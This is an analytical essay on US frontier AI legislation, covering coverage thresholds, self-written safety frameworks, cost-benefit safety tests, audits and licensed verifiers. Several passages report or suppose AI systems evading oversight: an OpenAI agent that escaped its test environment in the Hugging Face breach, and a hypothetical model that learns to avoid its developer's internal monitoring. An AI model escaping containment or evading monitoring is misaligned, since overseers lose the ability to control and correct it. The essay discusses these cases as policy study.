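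The spending test mainly determines which developers fall into the large tier. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The bill defines spending broadly, as anything attributable to developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, and a company cannot reduce the total by treating a cost as a long-term investment in its accounts.

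Duties accumulate from one tier to the next, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains:

- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It reports critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and it must obey emergency orders.
- A large frontier developer also publishes and follows a safety framework, hires an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so, regularly reports on risks from its internal use of models, and registers with the Under Secretary.
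- A very large frontier developer also retains a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment.

Representative Franklin defended this design by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is sensible for paperwork, but a smaller developer's model is not necessarily less dangerous. A transparency report must include the risk assessments that a developer conducted under its safety framework, but developers in the lowest tier do not need a framework, so they could apparently publish a valid report with no risk assessment.

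### Four invented firms

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to example companies with specific figures. Aster is a well-funded start-up that has sold almost nothing and spent $1.3 billion on AI research in the past year. Birch is a mid-sized laboratory that spent $1.2 billion on AI research and earned $400 million in the same year. Cobalt is a giant company. Dune sells software to accountants and has fine-tuned an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The last column assumes that Anthropic's "very large" models include all those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

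| Firm | Compute the firm used | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | FRONTIER Act | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 2 × 10^26 | $12 million | $2.4 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Inside |
| Birch | 4 × 10^26 | $900 million | $3 billion | Large | Frontier developer | Inside |
| Cobalt | 2 × 10^27 | $80 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Large | Inside |
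| Dune | 10^23 | $120 million | $15 million | Unclear | Probably outside | Outside |

Every scheme covers Cobalt. The federal bill would add to California's law by requiring a framework and an annual audit from a laboratory like Birch, which spends over $1 billion a year but has sales below $500 million.

Aster is the worrying case because it spends more than twice the threshold for a large developer, but its revenue is too low for it to count as one, so it needs no framework, audit or registration. If it keeps its model in-house, it also doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because only deployment triggers that requirement. The government might first hear from Aster when Aster reports a critical safety incident. Anthropic's "either/or" test would close this gap because high enough spending alone would make a company a large developer.

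Aster's position may also depend on what counts as "gross revenues", which the bill's definitions do not explain. If Aster kept $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn about $120 million over the 36 months, and it would need a safety framework only if that interest counted.

It is unclear whether Dune has trained a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. The bill includes the original training run when it counts compute, which brings the total for Dune's fine-tuned model to slightly more than 3 × 10^26 operations. On that reading, Dune has trained a frontier model. But Dune itself performed only 10^23 of those operations, about one part in 3,000, and it would be strange to call that training a frontier model. California's definition is clearer because it counts the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", words that the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

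If Dune counts as a frontier developer, so do many ordinary software companies that adapt open models, and each would owe transparency and incident reports. But if it doesn't count, a company could strip the safeguards from an open model without becoming a frontier developer. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047) gave fine-tuning its own compute threshold and required that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would have excluded Dune, but also anyone who removed safeguards for less money, so the bill did more to avoid burdening small firms than to address the safety problem.

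### Thresholds that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, decide whether "an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. A new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

Under the same section, the Under Secretary is to aim for thresholds that include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in both hardware and algorithms. Better hardware makes 10^26 operations cheaper, so the threshold covers more and smaller companies, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

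*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the gain appears only at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly. A hobbyist therefore benefits less than the eight-month rate implies. A company training just below 10^26 operations is already working at large scale, so the finding is less reassuring in its case.

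According to its technical report, the V3 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses 37 billion weights for each fragment of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. At six operations per weight per fragment, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, not counting earlier experiments. This is roughly 3% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and below even the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3, and reported results in mathematics and programming comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. R1 shows that a model can come close to the frontier while remaining far below the legal definition of it. Skill at mathematics does not show that a model poses catastrophic risk, however, so R1 is not proof that the rules omit a dangerous model.

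DeepSeek also tested distillation in its R1 paper. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit came from R1, but the FRONTIER Act's rule for counting compute does not mention the compute that went into a teacher model such as R1. Distillation could therefore let a developer produce a capable model without crossing the threshold.

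The count also excludes compute spent when a model runs. An experimental version of R1 solved 71% of the same competition's problems when it gave one answer to each. When the researchers took its most common answer out of 64 attempts at each problem, the score rose to 86.7% with the same weights. A legal definition based on training compute gives the model the same status however much compute it uses to answer. The user must pay for the extra computing each time, which limits this kind of gain in practice, but that would not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group.

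The compute threshold is still useful for catching the companies that reach a new capability first. These are usually the companies with the most computing power, since they can adopt better algorithms too. The threshold is less effective at catching a company that reaches the same capability a year or two later for a fraction of the cost. The findings in a bill in the Illinois General Assembly address this gap, stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

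The case for a one-way power is that it helps companies plan and leaves Congress to decide whether to expand a system with heavy penalties. Investors in a start-up below the threshold know that an official cannot bring it under the law by regulation. California's legislators made a similar choice. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definition of a covered developer and instead asked the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year from 2027. That process is slow, but the department can recommend either widening or narrowing the definition.

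The FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary lower a threshold, so Congress would have to act quickly if one needed lowering. Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Act guarantees two threshold reviews in a period that long. Letting the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold to a fixed limit, such as 10^25 operations, would preserve some certainty for companies while allowing the government to respond to rapid progress.

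### BSA's combined test

The test of both compute and capability in BSA's July letter is meant to spare "less advanced and lower-risk models". There is a good case for this. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations with models no longer near the frontier. Some large models may also have little dangerous knowledge because the developer removed it from the training data. A law that exempted such models would reward developers for removing it, whereas a threshold based on compute alone would cover the models either way.

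Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so a law that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities needs another rule to decide who must test, and when. If the test comes just before release, the law does not cover what happens during training and internal use, including theft of the weights and loss of control. For example, OpenAI had not released the model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

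A test result is also a lower bound on what a model can do, because it shows only what the testers got out of it with the prompts, tools and computing time they had. The 64-attempt experiment shows how much computing time alone can matter. If a low score frees a developer from regulation, it has a reason not to try hard when testing its own model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considered thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but saw practical problems with them.

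A law could use the two measures in sequence. A developer that passed the compute threshold would have to secure the model's weights, report incidents and submit to testing, and the test results would determine whether heavier duties applied. BSA's letter leaves room for this because it did not specify who should test or at what stage. The FRONTIER Act already includes a similar step among its duties. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Capability affects how the company must treat the model, but the law still covers the company if the model scores low.

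### Regulating the company or the model

These choices reflect a disagreement about what the law should regulate. A model-based law places duties on each model that meets a technical test, while an entity-based law places them on the company, which must manage its dangerous activities as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for the entity-based approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They proposed using a characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, as the main trigger for regulation.

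Many of the things a regulator cares about, such as security against theft, the honesty of internal testing, and a safety team's power to delay a release, are properties of the company rather than of any one set of weights. An entity-based law also handles distillation better. Suppose Cobalt trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, using outputs from its largest one. The smaller model would not be a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, so Cobalt's framework would not have to cover it. A law that regulated Cobalt's AI development as a whole could cover both models.

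Entity-based rules can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A spending test high enough to spare ordinary start-ups would also spare a group that copied a leading model cheaply. It could also wrongly cover companies such as a car maker that spends billions on self-driving software but has no general-purpose model. Most entity-based proposals therefore keep some test of the model. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists measures of company scale including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI and more than 500 AI employees. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the company must also control systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set.

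The FRONTIER Act is a hybrid in which a company comes under the law by developing a model that passes a compute test, and the company's size then determines most of its duties. This is a reasonable compromise, and the quarterly reports on internal use give the Act some of the reach of an entity-based law. But the company tests only add duties for developers that have already passed the compute test, so they do not help when that test misses a capable model.

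The AI Kill Switch Act is at the other end of the range because it covers only systems offered to third parties. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach involved an unreleased model in a structured test, and the bill excludes both unreleased models and structured tests.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may move further toward regulating the company. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the rewrite would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to build new models largely without people) and submit to audits of it. Developers do this inside their own laboratories, possibly long before they have a new model to release.

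## Safety standards and who writes them

Once a law covers a developer, someone has to decide how safe its models must be. One option is to let the developer write its own standard, provided it publishes and follows it. Another is for a government agency to specify what the developer's standard must contain. Government can also set the required level of safety and leave the developer to work out how to reach it.

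California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on safety standards that developers write themselves. The FRONTIER Act would specify the minimum those standards must contain and add a loosely worded safety level for the largest developers. Senator Maria Cantwell and a coalition of advocacy groups want the government to set the safety level itself.

### Self-written standards in California and New York

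The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. The text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. Condensed, they are:

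- the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, and how it tests models against them;
- the safeguards it applies in response, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its security for unreleased weights;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- its management of risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight;
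- its internal governance, its process for updating the framework, and its use of national standards, international standards and industry best practice (a developer might cite the European Union's code of practice here).

The law does not set a maximum level of risk. A developer could choose a threshold for biological danger that its rivals considered reckless and still comply, as long as it described the threshold and kept to it. Two companies' frameworks can also use different thresholds and tests, so comparing them may not show which company is more careful.

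The duty to comply turns a company's promise into a legal obligation. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This year's amendment lowered those limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. New York's ten items are nearly identical to California's, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each, which should make vagueness harder to defend.

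New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can consider requiring further reports or publications. This is a small step toward government control of the document's contents, but the power concerns what developers disclose and does not obviously let the office tell them which safeguards to use.

In both states a developer must review its framework every year and may rewrite it at any time, without approval or advance notice. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could apparently loosen a threshold that its next model was about to exceed, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later.

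### Minimum contents under the FRONTIER Act

Section 4(a) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a similar framework from large frontier developers nationwide. Its nine-item list has no separate item on applying safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, although other items mention mitigation. It also lacks California's item on managing the risks of internal use, so a developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but not how it would stop the model from evading oversight afterwards. This omission is odd because the bill was introduced two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach.

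The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could fill these gaps. Section 3(b) requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements" for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and to review the regulations at least once a year. They must cover every item in the list and may go further. Frameworks are due no earlier than a year after enactment, so developers would have about six months to write theirs after the regulations are issued.

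The Under Secretary's power under this provision depends on what "minimum requirements" means. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only the framework document, which might have to express its thresholds in terms an outsider could test. On a broad reading, it also covers the safety measures, so the regulations could bar developers from releasing a model with a certain biological capability unless its safeguards withstand a specified attack. The bill's text does not settle this, and a developer facing a demanding rule would probably argue for the narrow reading in court.

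Even the narrow reading would improve on California's law, because a company could still rewrite its framework but not go below the minimum. The Under Secretary would also have to publish draft rules and take comments. BSA and other associations that reserved judgment on the bill's details would then get another chance to influence those details, with much less public attention than during a vote in Congress.

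### What developers publish and what they can hide

All three laws also require a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In California and New York, every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. The FRONTIER Act requires both kinds of information from every frontier developer, with the summaries in a machine-readable format. The report can appear on the day of release, so outsiders can judge the developer's reasoning but have no time to object beforehand.

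For models that stay in-house, large developers send government a summary of their assessments of internal-use risks, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to tell the state. In New York, the office has to agree to the new schedule, and under the federal bill the Under Secretary would have to agree.

BSA opposes routine reporting of this kind, partly because it fears accidental disclosure. California and New York partly address this concern by exempting the internal-use reports from public-records requests and restricting which officials can see them.

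The FRONTIER Act has weaker confidentiality protections, and BSA could fairly object to that. Its express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers material from the licensed verifiers' work under section 5, but does not mention the internal-use summaries that developers submit under section 4. The general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information would probably protect most of what is in those summaries, but developers would reasonably want more certainty. Congress could fix this gap with one sentence. The gap is a poor reason to drop the summaries, which would give the government regular information about unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face breach.

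The redaction rules differ too. California and New York let a developer remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the word "necessary" and adds another ground, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Because a safety framework mostly describes such mechanisms, a developer could read this as permission to redact the most important parts.

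In return, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which neither state requires. The government would see more than California does now, though the public might see less. The Under Secretary could set standards for justifying redactions, but section 4 has no procedure for challenging excessive ones. Section 5 does have one for verifiers' reports.

The federal bill is also narrower on false statements. California forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, wherever they make them. The FRONTIER Act's ban applies only to statements in a transparency report, and only if the developer knew they were inaccurate or misleading. If a chief executive told a newspaper that the company had followed its framework, when both the executive and the company knew of serious breaches, California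 could seek a penalty but the federal ban would not apply. All three laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a company is following its framework, at least between audits, but some employees will know. SB 53 protects employees who report safety violations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California and Illinois also require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them a reasonable way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual, anonymized report on what these employees disclose.

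Neither the RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act has a whistleblower section, although the June draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would have banned retaliation against employees who reported violations of federal AI law. Under the FRONTIER Act, any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But nothing in the Act would prohibit an employer from firing an employee for making a report.

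Representative Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, Broadband Breakfast reported, and the American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April, includes support for AI whistleblowers. The sponsors may have dropped the protection from the FRONTIER Act because they expected to pass it elsewhere. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, federal regulators would depend heavily on developers' own accounts and on auditors the developers hired.

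### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act sets a safety standard for the largest developers' models. Its first definition describes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Very large developers would face this test, applied by licensed verifiers, but developers in the tier below would not.

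The test can be written as *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the expected benefits, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and *L* is the loss if it happens. Mitigation is acceptable when *p* is below *B*/*L*. The Act contains no formula and does not require anyone to express benefits and deaths in dollars, but a verifier who weighs probabilities and magnitudes has to make a similar comparison.

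Suppose Cobalt, the giant company from the earlier comparison of thresholds, wants to release a model and sell it for two years. It expects $20 billion in benefits, with $14 billion as its own profit and $6 billion going to customers and the public. The possible catastrophe is an engineered epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, plus $1 trillion in other damage, the loss would be $2 trillion. The only unknown left is the probability that the model causes such an epidemic during those two years.

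| Assumed probability | Expected loss | Counting all $20 billion | Counting only the $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4 billion | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 0.75% | $15 billion | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 3% | $60 billion | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

No AI model has caused an epidemic, so verifiers cannot calculate the probability from past cases. One verifier might reasonably start from the rarity of biological attacks and estimate 0.2%, while another might start from how much the model helps amateurs in tests and estimate 3%. The first would approve Cobalt's safeguards and the second would reject them, even if they agreed on everything else.

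In the middle row, the answer depends on whose benefits count, which the Act does not specify when it refers to "anticipated benefits". If Cobalt's profits count, its shareholders' gains can justify a risk to people who own no shares and never use the model. Excluding those profits lowers the highest acceptable probability from 1% to 0.3%. A strict verifier might also exclude any benefit that customers could already get from a competitor's model.

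The test also requires safeguards only up to the point where benefits exceed risks. Cobalt passes at a probability of 0.75%, with all benefits counted. If one more safeguard, costing $100 million, cut the probability to 0.25%, it would reduce the expected loss by $10 billion, a hundred times its cost, but the test would not require it. A better test would also require any further safeguard whose benefits clearly exceeded its cost.

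Because verifiers judge each developer separately, the risks can accumulate. If ten companies each released a model like Cobalt's, each with an independent 0.75% risk of causing an epidemic within two years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 7%. All ten would pass a test based on expected value if their profits counted as benefits. Many people would consider 7% intolerable whatever the total benefits, but the test can't account for that view.

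There is still a good case for weighing benefits. A rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk might ban every highly capable model, including those that could help develop medicines. The test would also push verifiers to state assumptions that developers can now keep to themselves. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, and could make the definition much less vague by using them to specify whose benefits count, over what period, and what to do when experts disagree about the probability.

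A developer that failed the test would not automatically face a penalty. Section 5 penalizes conduct such as refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to file a response to its findings. The Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter for a possible emergency order. Otherwise, the main consequence of failing would be an unfavorable report.

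### Cantwell's plan for NIST standards

Under Cantwell's proposed framework, NIST would write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for AI that could cause catastrophic harm (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, October 7, 2026). Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

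The standards would address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape secure testing environments. The last clearly reflects the summer's incidents. NIST would write separate standards for open-source models and regularly update all the standards.

A measurable standard would remove much of the discretion in the Cobalt example. An auditor could check whether the model gave more than a specified amount of help in a specified test, instead of estimating the probability of an epidemic. This seems feasible for some biological and cyber risks, but it is much less clear what an auditor should measure for loss of control. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

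NIST is not a regulator, and organizations mostly follow its guidance voluntarily, so Congress would have to give an agency the power to enforce the new standards. A ban on releasing unaudited models would not have applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. For cases like that, the plan depends on how well NIST's standards cover development and internal testing.

Cantwell's outline matters more now that the midterms have given her party the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found Democrats and Republicans both supporting bills that would require frontier developers to have a risk-based framework. The parties could easily support that requirement while disagreeing about whether the developer writes the framework, the government specifies its contents, or it has to meet a NIST standard.

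Two days after the outline appeared, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, responded with *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026). Londono accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". This condition is more about state law than about whether standards are voluntary or binding, since a preemptive statute could contain either kind.

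### How voluntary standards have performed

The Trump administration has been the most important supporter of voluntary standards. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", and Tam describes federal policy as largely favoring industry-led safeguards. The main argument for this approach is that developers understand their own models better than an agency does and can change a test in days. A binding standard that suits this year's models might require the wrong tests next year, and companies would still have to spend time on them.

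The history of safety frameworks supports part of this argument. The major developers were publishing frameworks before any state required them, and California's legislature called the practice an industry norm in SB 53's findings. But the legislature also found that not all developers provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting. Voluntary standards had worked only for the companies inclined to adopt them. The RAISE Act contains almost the same sentence as SB 53 about developers' reporting, which looks copied, so it adds little independent evidence.

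The Hugging Face breach is evidence against self-written standards more generally. By July 2026, SB 53 had for six months required large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI's agent still escaped its test environment, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI acknowledged responsibility. A single breach cannot show that OpenAI's framework was bad, since no standard prevents every accident, but it does show that a published framework does not guarantee that containment will hold or that the developer will be the first to tell the public when it fails.

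Companies also changed their own commitments in 2026. The six that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors. This goes beyond SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but does not require an audit. The Accord shows that companies can raise their standards faster than Congress can pass a law, at least after a summer of bad publicity. They can lower them just as quickly, because a company that abandoned the Accord would break no law, and one that weakened its framework in California would only have to publish the new text and an explanation.

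On September 16, before the Accord, 20 organizations and five individuals had asked Senate leaders for something stronger. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called for government, "not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI". They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies.

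Encode and the Secure AI Project also signed the letter. A California Senate floor analysis lists both among the sponsors of SB 53, which lets developers write their own standards. Less than a year after SB 53 became law, they described government-set standards as part of the minimum they expected from Congress. The letter cites the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for a strong response, though both groups may always have wanted more than they could get through California's legislature.

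The coalition slightly overstated the problem when it claimed that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. Developers publish frameworks and system cards, and some had disclosed their incidents. But those documents come from the companies themselves. California's first annual summaries of incident reports and employee disclosures are not due until January 2027, so when the coalition wrote, outsiders had little official evidence of how the frameworks worked in practice.

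The letter did not name the agency that should write the standards or say how much risk they should allow. Government standards can be weak too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the minimum requirements, and an administration that prefers self-policing could choose someone who would ask for very little. The federal floor that the coalition requested would limit the damage, because states could still pass stricter rules.

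## Outside testing, audits and licensed verifiers

A safety standard does little good if only the developer's own staff check compliance. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, complaining that AI companies "grade their own homework". As of early December 2026, no US frontier law in force requires an outside check. Illinois will require one from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would also require one.

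### Testing, auditing and judging adequacy

People use the word "audit" for several jobs. Suppose Cobalt, the invented giant from the earlier examples, promises in its safety framework not to release a model that helps amateurs complete more than 20% of the steps in making a dangerous virus. A capability tester measures how many steps amateurs complete with the model's help. A compliance auditor checks that Cobalt ran the test, recorded the result honestly and kept its promise, so Cobalt could pass this audit even if it had set the limit at 90%. A verifier of adequacy judges whether 20% is too high and whether the test was any good.

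| Check | Who does it now | Who would do it under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Developers, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, private evaluators | Developers and any outside testers they use; IVOs, if their methods include tests |
| Does the developer follow its framework? | Developers' own staff | An outside auditor, every year, for large developers |
| Is the framework good enough? | Developers, and critics who read what they publish | A licensed IVO, for very large developers |

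Outside testing is the most developed of these checks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test a company's models only if the company agrees. As government bodies, they can draw on official knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack, but neither certifies models as safe. Private evaluators include METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, and Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave. Both belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organizations.

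In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Unlike testers who arrive a few weeks before release, evaluators who work inside a company all year can watch a model during training and internal use. An embedded evaluator would have had a better chance of noticing a problem with the model behind the Hugging Face breach. But no law prevents either company from ending the arrangement. Embedded evaluators may also come to share the company's views, a familiar worry about the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks.

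Senator Cantwell's October outline would require some of this testing. It calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give testers enough access to assess risks and investigate serious incidents.

Compliance auditing has barely begun, and the signatories of the White House Accord still have to hire their external auditors. No outsider is yet formally responsible for judging whether a US developer's framework is adequate.

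### The FRONTIER Act's annual audit

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required large developers to go to licensed verifiers twice a year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, splits the work between licensed verifiers and ordinary auditors. Under section 4(c), the auditor who checks a large developer's compliance each year does not need a license but must have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety.

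The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. This assessment may be the most useful part, because a framework may give the head of safety the right to delay a release, and an auditor who interviews staff can find out whether the company has ever let that person use it.

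Developers have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks and hire their auditors. The first auditor could therefore start work on the day the framework appears, with almost no record of compliance to examine. The subsection sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

The developer must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems the audit reasonably requires. But it may restrict note-taking and copying, and may let the auditor read documents only on its premises. These restrictions are sensible for material a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. They also make it harder for an auditor to compare documents or prove later what they contained, and the bill does not say the restrictions must be reasonable.

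Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is unclear about whether the government gets the full report. Section 4(c) gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access only to a redacted report, while section 4(f) requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full text. The sponsors presumably meant the Under Secretary to receive the full report, and could fix this by changing a few words.

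### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The idea of an independent verification organization comes largely from Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted it to legislators around the country. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. Under Fathom's model, the government decides what result it wants, and licensed private bodies compete to find good ways of checking for it. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the FRONTIER Act therefore uses the industry's own specialists and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

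An applicant for a license would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, metrics and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks could advise on licenses.

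The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its methods become obsolete, it loses its independence, or it departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, and perhaps to recommend every safeguard they can think of to avoid blame later.

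An IVO assesses the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It reviews models used internally as well as those released. It can subcontract to specialists, so an accounting firm could hold the license and pay a group like METR to do the technical testing. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, and the IVO would stay responsible for the result.

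The system would start slowly. A very large developer would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with spare capacity. Suppose Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027. The licensing regulations would be due by December 28. If the first license followed on April 1, 2028, Cobalt could wait until April 1, 2029 to hire its IVO, and the first report might not arrive until October 2029. The bill sets a deadline for the regulations but none for issuing a license, so an administration that disliked the system could stop it from starting.

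### An assessment from report to publication

Once an IVO has started work, most of the deadlines are short. Suppose Cobalt's IVO delivers a report on March 1.

| Deadline | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | March 1 | The IVO sends its report to Cobalt and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| Day 14 | March 15 | Cobalt tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations |
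| Within 7 more days | March 22 | The IVO gives Cobalt a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| Day 30 | March 31 | Cobalt files a response with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
| Within 6 months | September 1 | The IVO delivers its next report |

Sending the report to both recipients at once prevents Cobalt from withholding unfavorable findings. The IVO must also disclose any material limits on its access, and a senior official at the IVO must certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.

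The public would see less, because Cobalt has to publish the redacted report but not the IVO's later opinion on its remedies. Readers could learn in March that the IVO found a serious weakness without ever finding out whether the IVO thought Cobalt had dealt with it.

The IVO's job continues between reports. Suppose the IVO concludes on May 10 that its March finding no longer holds because a model has learned to avoid Cobalt's internal monitoring. It has until May 17 to send a supplemental report to Cobalt and the Under Secretary. If it takes the full week, Cobalt must reply by May 24, the IVO must give its opinion by May 31, and Cobalt must file its response with the government by June 7. Section 5 does not require Cobalt to publish the supplemental report.

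If the IVO decides that the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, in this case by May 13, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. All these deadlines run from the IVO's own determination, so an IVO that has worrying evidence but is still unsure can investigate for weeks without missing one. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

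### Illinois and California

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state enacted the requirement despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

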